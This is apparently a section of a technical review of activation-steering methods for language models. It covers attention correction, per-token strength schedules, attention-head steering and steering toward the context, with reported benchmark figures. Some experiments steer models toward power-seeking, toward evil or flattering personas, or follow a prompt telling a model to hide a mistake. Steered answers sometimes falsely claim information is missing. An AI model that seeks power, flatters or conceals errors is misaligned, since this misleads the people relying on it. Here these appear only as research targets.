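| Source token | (3, −1) | 3 | 79% | 2 | 42% |
| Token B | (1, 1) | 1 | 11% | 2 | 42% |
| Token C | (1, 0) | 1 | 11% | 1 | 16% |

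The source token's share is e³ / (e³ + e + e) = 79% before steering and e² / (e² + e² + e) = 42% after. If steering had raised all three scores by 1, the share would still be 79%.

Luo and colleagues found that attention in real models concentrates on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. The researchers call these focus tokens and the rest tail tokens.

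They then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking answers at a strength of 4 while it worked on unrelated tasks. The focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%, where a case is one attention head at one generation step. Stronger steering made such losses more common.

### Correcting the attention shift

Removing every change in attention would also remove the effect of steering, because a query acts only through the attention weights. When Luo and colleagues removed just some of the main directions in which keys vary, most of the steering effect disappeared.

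Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), removes only the parts of the vector that shift attention between focus tokens and tail tokens:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. For each head, identify the focus tokens and the tail tokens.
2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences.
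3. Rank the heads by how strongly the steering vector affects the gap between focus and tail scores, and select the top 20%.
4. In the selected heads, subtract the parts of the vector that lie along the directions from step 2. The other heads keep the original vector.
5. Add the vectors to the queries while the model generates text.

In the example above, the source token is the only focus token. Subtracting the other keys from its key gives (2, −2) and (2, −1), and the main direction of these differences is about (0.79, −0.62). Removing that direction from the steering vector (0, 1) leaves about (0.49, 0.62). The steered scores become 3.83, 2.11 and 1.49, which give attention weights of 79%, 14% and 7%. This restores the source token's original share, but steering can still move attention between the other two tokens.

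The table compares SKOP with ordinary query steering and contrastive activation addition on Llama 3.1 8B. The TruthfulQA score is higher when more answers are both true and informative. The other columns give accuracy on science questions (ARC), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
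| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Contrastive activation addition improved TruthfulQA scores the most but reduced ARC and HellaSwag scores to about the level of random guessing. SKOP kept nearly all of the effect of query steering and lost far less accuracy. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern, with GSM8K scores of 79.0 without steering, 20.4 with query steering and 66.4 with SKOP.

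Careful steering would do less damage than these figures indicate. The researchers chose the strength that gave the largest steering effect, without limiting side effects. They also applied contrastive activation addition at every layer, whereas most users apply it at one. The accuracy scores are averages over four steering targets, including power-seeking, so the GSM8K score of 14.0 does not describe the truthfulness vector alone.

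SADI, a method that adapts the change to each input, steered more strongly than SKOP but lost somewhat more accuracy. It scored 75.9 on TruthfulQA and 58.6 on GSM8K.

### Does the attention shift cause the damage?

When SKOP removes part of a steering vector, the direction of that part matters much more for preserving accuracy than its length. Luo and colleagues tested this by shortening the vectors in the selected heads to the length they would have after SKOP, while keeping their original directions. The TruthfulQA score was almost the same, at 64.5 against 64.1 with SKOP, but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was only 36.4, against 62.6 with SKOP.

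A second test split the vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered only the selected heads. The last column shows how often the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention.

| Vector in the selected heads | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag and GSM8K | Large attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
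| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The part of the vector that SKOP keeps produces 88% of the whole vector's improvement on TruthfulQA but 21% of its accuracy loss. When both parts have the same length, the part it removes steers slightly less and does far more damage.

This is strong evidence about query steering. Queries affect only attention, so all the damage from steering them must begin there, and the experiment identifies shifts from focus tokens to tail tokens as the main cause. The experiment does not establish what happens next. An attention head that attends to the wrong tokens may also pass unusual activations to later layers, so the two mechanisms could reinforce each other.

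Some of the wrong answers show what lost attention looks like in the text. One GSM8K question gives the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asks for the total with a tip. Steered towards power-seeking, the model replied that "the cost of the pizza is not provided". The researchers counted such false claims in the answers to 100 questions at a strength of 5:

| Method | Correct answers | False claims of missing information | Power-seeking score |
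|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Query steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

Answers that falsely claim information is missing misreport what the prompt contains, so they are the study's closest measure of faithfulness. SKOP almost eliminated these false claims at nearly the same power-seeking score. However, they can account for at most half of the 22-percentage-point drop in accuracy that query steering caused.

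### Losing facts in long texts

Redirected attention should do more damage in long texts, because attention is divided among more tokens. Suppose the important token's attention score is 12 points above that of every other token, and steering narrows the gap to 10. With 1,000 other tokens, the important token's share of attention falls from 99% to 96%. With 16,000 other tokens, it falls from 91% to 58%.

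Luo and colleagues tested this by hiding a fact in a long text and asking Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve it while they steered the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks.

| Text length (tokens) | Retrieval, no steering | Retrieval, query steering | Retrieval, SKOP | Quotation marks, query steering | Quotation marks, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 88.5% | 84.6% |
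| 4,000 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 79.8% |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% | 36.4% | 71.6% |

Query steering had almost no effect on retrieval in the shortest texts but reduced it from 97.8% to 72.6% in the longest. SKOP recovered more than half of this loss but left retrieval almost 10 percentage points below normal.

Quotation marks, the property steered in this test, are unrelated to the hidden fact, so the errors did not come from a conflict between the steering direction and the text. The result is therefore relevant to people who summarise long documents, even if they steer only for style. But the test covers only one model and one formatting instruction, and finding one fact is easier than summarising a document.

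### From query steering to the residual stream

The derivation above covers query steering, but most of the methods in earlier sections add a vector to the residual stream. This changes the queries, keys, values and feedforward calculations together. Luo and colleagues leave the full analysis to future work.

They do analyse a case in between, in which the same vector is added to every token's input to an attention head, after rescaling. If this changes the query by λa and every key by λb, the new score for token j, before division by √d, is:

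(q + λa) · (kⱼ + λb) = q · kⱼ + λ(q · b) + λ(a · kⱼ) + λ²(a · b)

The terms λ(q · b) and λ²(a · b) are the same for every token j, so softmax cancels them. Only λ(a · kⱼ), the same term as in query steering, changes the attention weights. Steering also changes the values, so a head can receive altered information even from a token whose attention weight stays the same.

In ordinary activation addition, the other two terms may not cancel. The vector is added to the residual stream before rescaling, so it changes activations with small norms more than those with large norms. When steering starts after the prompt, it also changes the keys of the generated tokens but not those of the source text.

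Under the simplified formula, each generated token's score gains λ(q · b) + λ²(a · b), divided by √d, relative to the scores of the source tokens. If this amount is positive, attention moves from the source text to the model's own output, and if it is negative, the reverse happens. For example, if the source text has 60% of a head's attention and the generated text has 40%, a gain of 1 for every generated token reduces the source's share to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e) = 36%. This is an inference from the formula, and the direction and size of the effect in real summaries would have to be measured.

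Contrastive activation addition harmed performance on mathematics even more than query steering did. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because activations outside the normal range could cause the same harm.

### Explaining invented facts in summaries

Weaker attention to the source could explain some of the errors that Braun and colleagues found in steered summaries. If a model draws less on an article, it must rely more on its general knowledge and the words it has already written. It could then write fluent sentences about plausible events that the article does not report.

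A simpler explanation is that steering directly makes the wrong word more probable. Suppose the unsteered model gives "criticised" a probability of 90% and "praised" 10%. If the steering vector raises the score of "praised" by 3 relative to "criticised", the probability of "praised" becomes (e³ / 9) / (1 + e³ / 9) = 69%. The model could attend to the right sentence in the article and still write the wrong word.

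The direct effect fits errors that match the steering direction, such as praise in place of criticism. Weaker attention better explains errors unrelated to that direction, such as the false claim about Singapore Airlines in the positive summary. Single examples cannot establish the cause, because unsteered models make unrelated errors too.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could steer summaries towards positive sentiment, with and without a correction that preserves attention to the source, and adjust the steering strengths until both sets are equally positive. If the corrected summaries contained fewer unsupported claims, redirected attention would be at least partly responsible. If they contained just as many, even though the correction had preserved attention, the direct effect on word choice would be the more likely cause.

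## Reducing the damage

Lowering the steering strength reduces the damage, but it also weakens the intended effect. Researchers have tried to keep more of the effect by limiting how far activations move, steering fewer tokens, steering only a small part of the model, or training the intervention to imitate a prompt. Each of these methods is worth using only if it does less damage than ordinary steering at the same steering accuracy.

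### Limiting how far activations move

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steer with sparse autoencoder features and add three safeguards:

1. **Restore the length.** After adding the vector, rescale the new activation to its original length.
2. **Cap the projection.** Measure how far the new activation lies along the steering direction. If this is outside a set range, move the activation along that direction to the nearest end of the range.
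3. **Penalise repetition.** When choosing the next token, lower the scores of tokens the model has already written.

In formulas, with v scaled to length one and ‖h‖ for the length of h, the first two are:

restored activation = h' × ‖h‖ / ‖h'‖

capped activation = h' + (c − h' · v) v

Here c is the value of h' · v after limiting it to the range.

In the earlier example about formal letters, h = (1, 1, 0) and the steering direction is (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). A strength of 3 gives h' = (3, 2, 2), which is almost three times as long as h. Scaling h' back to the length of h gives (1.03, 0.69, 0.69). The projection of h' onto the steering direction is 4, so capping it at 2 instead would give (1.67, 1.33, 0.67), the same result as a strength of 1. A cap therefore acts as a lower strength for tokens that would otherwise go too far along the steering direction.

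In a test on part of a toxicity-reduction task with Gemma 2 2B, perplexity fell from about 82 to 30 with all three safeguards on, and repetition of three- and four-word sequences fell by about two-thirds.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of each safeguard. The penalty targets repetition directly, so it may account for much of the improvement. Length restoration may have contributed little, since *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that it made little difference on its own.

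The safeguards' effect on steering accuracy is also unknown. Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the safeguards do not weaken steering, but they do not report toxicity scores with and without them. The example shows that a cap can weaken steering.

The test measured fluency, not faithfulness to a source. A repetition penalty poses a risk for summaries because some software also applies it to tokens in the prompt, which discourages the model from using the names and terms in the source text.

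### Steering a random share of the tokens

The main proposal in *A Coin Flip Per Token* is to leave some tokens alone:

1. Steer every token at a range of strengths, and choose the strongest effect that keeps perplexity and repetition stable.
2. Generate again at that strength, but add the vector to each token only with probability p.
3. Compare the results for several values of p.

The table shows the results on Gemma 2 2B. Both effects are changes in a classifier's probability, so the maximum is 1.

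| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction from steering 87% of them, but only 43% of the increase in fear. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from full steering. For fear and sadness, keeping over 75% of the effect required steering 70% of the tokens.

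A second version steers only the start of a text. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered the first 32 tokens in 90% of the texts, toxicity fell by 0.230, although this covered only 27% of all tokens. Fear rose by only 0.070. Changing the direction of a text early may be enough to avoid toxicity, but an emotion has to keep appearing in the words.

Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens reduces damage. However, the main comparisons used a fixed steering strength, so they do not show whether this works better than lowering the strength at every token. The best strength also tended to rise as the share of tokens fell, which would offset some of the benefit.

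These tests measure fluency but not faithfulness, and a text can score high for the emotion without making sense. With p = 0.5, one continuation moved from a disclaimer about medical advice to a Covid infection and included "I'm scared of dying so please don't die". The classifier gave it a fear probability of 0.98, the same as with full steering.

### Lowering the strength once the text has the property

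A text that is already in Italian needs little further steering towards Italian. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, used this idea to set a new strength for every token:

1. Compute the probabilities of the next token without steering and with a steering strength of 2.
2. Keep only the most probable tokens from each list, combine the two sets, and rescale the probabilities so that each list sums to one.
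3. Measure how much the lists differ, and use the result as the strength for this token, up to a maximum of 2.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a token's probability without steering and q its probability with steering, the strength is:

α = min( sum of p × log(p / q), 2 )

Suppose the model is about to answer a question in English, and steering should make it answer in Italian. Without steering, "Two" has a probability of 0.9 and "Due", the Italian word for two, has 0.1. Steering reverses these figures. The divergence is 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 = 1.76, so the steering is strong. A few words later, the text is in Italian, and steering only changes the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1. The strength is then 0.04.

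The researchers compared this method with three simpler schedules on Mistral 7B, a small instruction-tuned model. Steering only the first token often failed. In one case it produced "Due", but the model continued it as English, writing "Due to the arid climate". Steering at a constant strength worked better but produced nonsense when the strength was too high. Lowering the strength steadily to zero preserved fluency better.

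The dynamic method gave the best balance of steering accuracy and perplexity in most tests that combined a language with informal or unsafe content. The steering strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. The method needs extra computation because the model has to predict with and without steering at every step.

The evidence on fluency is weak. The perplexity score measures how well the steered model predicts an answer that the unsteered model wrote with the help of examples, so it mixes fluency with steering accuracy. The setting that produced the fluent English answer scored 26.75 above the baseline, while one that produced broken Italian scored only 5.09 above it. The evaluation did not measure faithfulness to a source.

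### Learning when to steer

Instead of comparing predictions, a small classifier can decide how much steering each token needs. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train one for each layer:

1. Collect texts with the unwanted property and neutral texts that steering should leave alone. The main experiment used 32 of each, plus 32 examples of the desired behaviour to build the steering vector.
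2. Average the activations over each text and reduce them to five principal components.
3. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the unwanted texts from the neutral ones.
4. During generation, use the classifier's probability g, between 0 and 1, to scale the steering at each token.

For activation addition, the new activation is h + gαv. If α is 4, a token with g = 0.05 gets a strength of 0.2 and one with g = 0.9 gets 3.6. A classifier that cannot distinguish the two groups gives values of g around 0.5, so the method behaves much like ordinary steering at half the strength.

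The table compares contrastive activation addition with and without the classifier. For each method, the researchers considered only settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3%, and chose the one with the least toxicity.

| Model | Toxicity: no steering | Steering | With classifier | Perplexity: no steering | Steering | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
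| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 13.65 | 14.27 | 14.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 14.81 | 15.52 | 14.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 10.66 | 11.12 | 11.02 |

The classifier allowed a larger reduction in toxicity with slightly lower perplexity, and it changed MMLU scores by less than 0.2 percentage points. It weakens steering slightly at a given strength, so the benefit comes from using a higher strength.

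However, both limits concern text that needs no steering. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia sentences, where the classifier should mostly switch steering off. A low score therefore does not show that the model's output is fluent when steering is on.

In one example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxic content. Given a story about an old man in a forest, ordinary steering produced a sentence about programming, while steering with the classifier continued the story. Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, steering with the classifier avoided bananas but produced "He lives in the file".

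This method suits properties that should be removed wherever they occur, such as insults in a translation. It helps less when every sentence of a summary needs a new style, because steering must stay on for much of the text. The main tests did not measure faithfulness to a source.

### Moving activations to a set value

Adding the same vector everywhere pushes some activations further than they need to go. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests two alternatives. Both start with a linear classifier that separates examples with and without the property:

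1. Find the classifier's boundary, m, along the steering direction.
2. For each token, measure the activation's position along that direction, p = h · v, where v has length one.
3. If p is at or above m, leave the activation unchanged.
4. If p is below m, move the activation. **Steer-to-target** moves it to a fixed position s. **Steer-to-mirror** adds 2α(m − p)v, which at α = 1 moves it as far above the boundary as it was below.

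Suppose the boundary is 2 and the target is 6. The table gives each token's new position, with a fixed addition of 5 for comparison:

| Original position | Fixed addition | Steer-to-target | Steer-to-mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The mirror method barely moves a token that is just below the boundary, whereas the target method moves it all the way to 6.

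The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide a mistake or dismiss an upset user, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence. "All tokens" includes the prompt.

| Property | Method | Score, all tokens | Coherence | Score, response only | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No steering | 24 | 94 | – | – |
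| Honesty | Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | 38 | 91 |
| Honesty | Steer-to-target | 77 | 87 | 42 | 89 |
| Honesty | Steer-to-mirror | 62 | 89 | 42 | 91 |
| Compassion | No steering | 25 | 88 | – | – |
| Compassion | Fixed addition | 78 | 87 | 62 | 93 |
| Compassion | Steer-to-target | 75 | 91 | 62 | 94 |
| Compassion | Steer-to-mirror | 71 | 95 | 62 | 94 |

With steering at all tokens, the mirror method scored 8 points higher than fixed addition on coherence but 7 points lower on compassion when the target was compassion. When the target was honesty, it scored 13 points lower on honesty and no higher on coherence.

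The benefit is clearer on other measures. Fixed addition lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, including MMLU, while the mirror method preserved them best. The target method preserved ability in most cases, except under honesty steering on Llama, where the activations for many ordinary tokens lay below or near the boundary. In conversations of five or ten turns, fixed addition led to the most repetition and the mirror method to the least. Some of the mirror method's advantage may reflect weaker steering, because the researchers did not compare the methods at equal honesty or compassion scores.

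The best settings were not mild either. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest example and 24 above the average compassionate one. These figures are less extreme than they sound, because the standard deviations come from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. Still, a fixed target prevents excessive steering only if the target is reasonable.

Steering only the response leaves the activations for a source text unchanged, but in this test it lowered the honesty score under fixed addition from 75 to 38. The loss may be smaller for an ordinary summary, because the test prompt contained an instruction to deceive, which steering the prompt may have weakened.

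The honesty judge compared answers with a fact stated in the prompt, which resembles a faithfulness check, but the researchers were steering the model to disclose that fact. The test does not measure whether steering for something else, such as tone, would distort a source. The threshold that Braun and colleagues used for summaries works similarly, and it usually weakened both the damage and the intended effect.

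### Steering a few attention heads

Another way to limit side effects is to steer only the part of the model that produces the property. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues tried this in *Steering at the Source* (2026) after finding that common tests missed serious damage from steering the residual stream.

Researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, flattering, fact-inventing, humorous, passionate and defeatist. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers for coherence, including clarity and the absence of hallucinations. Coherence collapsed soonest when they steered towards a persona.

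Other measures gave little warning:

- **Knowledge.** MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the fact-inventing one, even at strengths where the text had already fallen apart.
- **Perplexity.** On Qwen, the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered text did not follow the loss of coherence. On Llama it did so only roughly.
- **Following instructions.** Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys instructions such as length limits, fell modestly and only after coherence had collapsed.

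MMLU can miss this damage because a multiple-choice answer is very short, so errors have no time to build up.

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to steer, since it carries information about everything the model is processing. They looked for the attention heads in which a persona first appears:

1. Have the model answer 20 questions under five pairs of instructions, one in each pair asking for the persona and the other for its absence.
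2. Compute a difference of means at every layer, averaging over the tokens of each answer.
3. Find the attention layer after which the direction of this vector changes sharply and then stays stable. This was layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama.
4. Compute each head's contribution to the vector at that layer, and take its dot product with the whole vector.
5. Select the heads with the highest scores, and add to each one its own difference of means while the model writes.

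Suppose a layer has three heads, which contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The whole vector is their sum, (3, 2), and the scores are 11, 3 and −1. The first head contributes most of the persona, and the third works slightly against it.

In both models, the same three heads scored highly for all six personas. As a check, the researchers set high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero while instructing it to adopt a persona. The persona largely disappeared, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Setting random heads to zero did not have this effect.

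The next table compares places in the model to apply steering. Each figure is the average persona score that the method could reach at coherence levels of 80 out of 100 or higher, so it accounts for both control and damage.

| Where the vector is added | Humorous, Qwen | Defeatist, Llama | Fact-inventing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feedforward step | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
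| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Selected heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Across tests of adding and suppressing each persona, the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama came from steering towards the evil, flattering and fact-inventing personas. The coherence score penalises hallucinations, so successfully steering towards the fact-inventing persona lowers it by definition.

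This is good evidence that where steering is applied matters, because the comparison covers a range of steering strengths and requires a minimum level of coherence. But the gain is large for humour on Qwen and small for the defeatist persona on Llama. Two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, had similar heads spread over several layers, which makes it harder to select heads.

A coherence score that takes hallucinations into account comes closer to measuring faithfulness than a fluency score does. But the main tests did not compare answers with a source text.

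### Imitating the effect of a prompt

The remaining approach trains the intervention instead of correcting a fixed vector. Heyman and Vandeputte start from what an instruction does to a model's activations:

1. Have the model answer a question with an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user. Keep answers that show the property and are coherent.
2. Feed each answer back to the model twice, once after the question with the instruction and once after the question alone. Subtracting the activations gives the instruction's effect on every token.
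3. Train an intervention to reproduce that effect when the instruction is absent.
4. During generation, multiply the intervention by a steering strength as usual.

The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, which a constant vector cannot reproduce. The trained intervention therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

h' = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

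Training sets the steering vector z, the weights w and the number b. If w · h + b is −0.4, the token gets no steering, and if it is 1.5, the token gets 1.5αz. In the main version, training minimises the squared difference between the activations produced by the intervention and those produced by the instruction. This includes differences in later layers, which discourages changes that would disrupt those layers.

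With coherence matched to that of prompting on Qwen2.5 7B, this version scored 60.9 for the intended traits, compared with 48.8 for a trained vector with a constant strength. Both methods steered only one layer. When every layer was steered, varying the strength by token made little difference.

The method worked less well for some formatting instructions, whose effect a single direction could not reproduce. Training on the probability of the finished answer usually gave better results. On Gemma 2 2B, answers steered at every layer expressed concepts more strongly than prompted answers did, but they were noticeably less relevant to the question.

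Heyman and Vandeputte call an intervention faithful when it closely matches the effect of the instruction. Faithfulness to a source text is a different property, which their main tests do not measure. The drop in relevance is a reason for caution about using the method on summaries.

### An order in which to try them

A sensible approach is to start with the remedies that need the least extra work, add them one at a time, and after each addition compare fluency and faithfulness with those of ordinary steering at the same steering accuracy.

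1. **Lower the strength and steer only the response.** This costs nothing and gives a baseline that every other remedy has to beat.
2. **Cap the projection or use steer-to-mirror.** Both can reuse the examples that produced the vector. Steer-to-mirror has better evidence that it preserves general ability.
3. **For tone or persona, steer selected attention heads.** In most tests, this gave more control at a given coherence than steering the residual stream. It needs no training, but the user has to find the heads in each model.
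4. **To remove a property, steer fewer tokens or train a classifier to scale the steering.** Random selection is quicker to try. The classifier is better suited to material that rarely contains the property.
5. **For long source texts, try the attention correction SKOP.** It is harder to set up, but it improved retrieval of a fact from a long text during steering.
6. **Train an intervention to imitate a prompt.** This takes the most work and requires a prompt that already produces the property, so the user should first check whether that prompt is good enough by itself.

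## Steering a model towards its source text

Steering can also make a model rely more on its source text. This is useful when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training, because the model may then ignore the text. In an example from *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram et al., 2026), the prompt stated that Brian Niccol was the chief executive of Starbucks, but Llama 3.1 8B named Kevin Johnson. When the researchers steered the model towards the text in the prompt, it answered "Brian Niccol".

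### Building the contrast

The steering vector comes from asking a model the same question with and without a passage that contradicts its memory. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" answers Paris from memory. If the prompt begins with "The capital of France is Lyon", a model that follows the passage answers Lyon.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, run both kinds of prompt for many questions and record the activation at the last token:

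v = average activation for the question alone − average activation with the passage

A positive strength therefore pushes the model towards Paris and a negative one towards Lyon. The researchers only use questions that the model answers correctly from memory, even when they are reworded. The model must also switch to the passage's answer when the prompt includes the passage. The researchers add the vector to one activation, at the last token of the prompt.

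The two prompts also differ in that only one contains a passage. To test whether this mattered, Lou and colleagues built two more vectors, one from passages that agreed with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. All three vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. On MacNoise, a set of questions with altered passages, the model gave the passage's answer 27% of the time without steering. This rose to 45% with the vector from conflicting passages, but only to 31% and 34% with the other two. The vector therefore partly represents the presence of a passage, but the conflict makes it more effective.

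### ContextFocus

Anand and colleagues contrast a prompt containing only a question with one that adds both a passage and an instruction to answer only from that passage. They average the difference in activations over 1,501 examples from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in each passage with a wrong one. They use 20 wordings of the instruction so that the vector does not depend on any one of them. They then add the vector to every generated token at one middle layer, with a strength of 2.

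Both parts of the contrast, the passage and the instruction, help. On NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time without steering. A vector for the passage alone raised this to 67.0%, one for the instruction alone to 64.0%, and the combined vector to 75.4%.

The main test used ConFiQA, which contains questions about passages with false facts. Some questions need one fact, and others need several steps of reasoning. The researchers compared ContextFocus with three alternatives:

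- **ContextDPO** fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that follow the context.
- **COIECD** compares the model's predictions under different contexts before choosing each token.
- **An opinion prompt** presents the passage as something "Bob said" and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion".

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer, using 1,500 questions of each type:

| Method | One fact | Several steps, one false fact | Several steps, several false facts |
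|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.3% | 30.2% | 12.5% |
| COIECD | 35.5% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| ContextDPO | 58.4% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| ContextFocus | 70.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Opinion prompt | 70.4% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Opinion prompt and ContextDPO | 81.1% | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| Opinion prompt and ContextFocus | 77.5% | 48.9% | 48.6% |

ContextFocus greatly improved results on all three types of question and beat fine-tuning on two of them. Computing the vector took about 13 minutes, while fine-tuning on the full training set took more than five hours. But for questions that need one fact, rewording the prompt worked just as well. Adding the opinion prompt to ContextFocus improved results on those questions but worsened them on the other two types.

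The case for steering is weaker on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The opinion prompt alone scored 52.1% and 50.6% on the two types of multi-step question, while ContextFocus alone scored 47.3% and 40.9%. Combining them gave the best results, 54.5% and 53.4%.

**Effect on fluency.** Anand and colleagues measured repetition instead of perplexity. They counted an output as repetitive if more than 5% of it, by a weighted score, consisted of immediate repeats of one to three tokens. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 questions:

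| Strength | Passage's answer | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 52.9% |

A strength of 2 is clearly the best of these, but steered answers averaged only 16 tokens, so the result may not hold for longer texts. The measure also misses other faults, such as the answer "Brian Nic" at a strength of 3. A perplexity test would be useful because Zhao, Gao and colleagues write in *Resonant Context Anchoring* that earlier methods to stop models ignoring their context often raise perplexity.

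### Using sparse autoencoder features

One can steer with features from a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of means. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) introduced one such method, SpARE, which selects the features whose activity is most closely related to whether the model follows the context or its memory.

Lou and colleagues compared SpARE with ContextFocus and their own vector on NQ-Swap. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the passage's answer and not the remembered one:

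| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4% | 36.7% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| ContextFocus | 56.8% | 42.3% | 58.1% | 51.2% |
| SpARE | 52.7% | 54.4% | 68.3% | 55.9% |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 55.5% | 56.0% | 65.4% | 60.2% |

None of the three is best on every model. ContextFocus improved Llama's score by 7 percentage points here, compared with 20 in its developers' own test on the same dataset. The two studies used different prompts and scoring rules, which may explain the gap.

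SpARE can steer more than 50 features in a single layer, and many of them may be unnecessary. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that some single features worked better than the whole set. Their method, KPI, activates each feature in turn and records which others become more active. It then steers only the features that many others activate. On Gemma 2 9B, this left eight features.

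They tested KPI on NQ-Swap questions for which the model had ignored the passage, and separately on questions without a conflict:

| Model | Conflict: SpARE | Conflict: KPI | No conflict: SpARE | No conflict: KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 50.7% | 84.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 99.2% |

Without steering, the models correctly answered at least 99% of the questions that involved no conflict. KPI's clearest advantage is therefore that it does less harm on questions the models already answer correctly.

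The most effective features also increased attention to the answer in the passage. In contrast, Luo and colleagues found that steering for unrelated properties drew attention away from important tokens.

### How models choose between context and memory

Steering along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model does not normally use that direction to choose between the context and its memory. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a single direction, in one layer, that controls which one a model follows. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested whether natural differences along such a direction affect the choice.

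Qwen2.5 7B followed the context 90% of the time when the prompt confidently stated a false claim about an object, such as "The grass is definitely purple". When the prompt presented the claim as an unverified rumour, the model followed the context only 14% of the time.

The researchers found a direction for this stated authority by contrasting confident and doubtful versions of true claims. They then swapped the amount of that direction between matching prompts with false claims. If s is the direction, with length one, and z is the activation's position along it, the swap for the doubtful prompt is:

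h' = h + (z of the confident prompt − z of the doubtful prompt) s

For example, if the two positions are 5 and 2, the swap adds 3s and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers made the swap at eight layers, in both directions.

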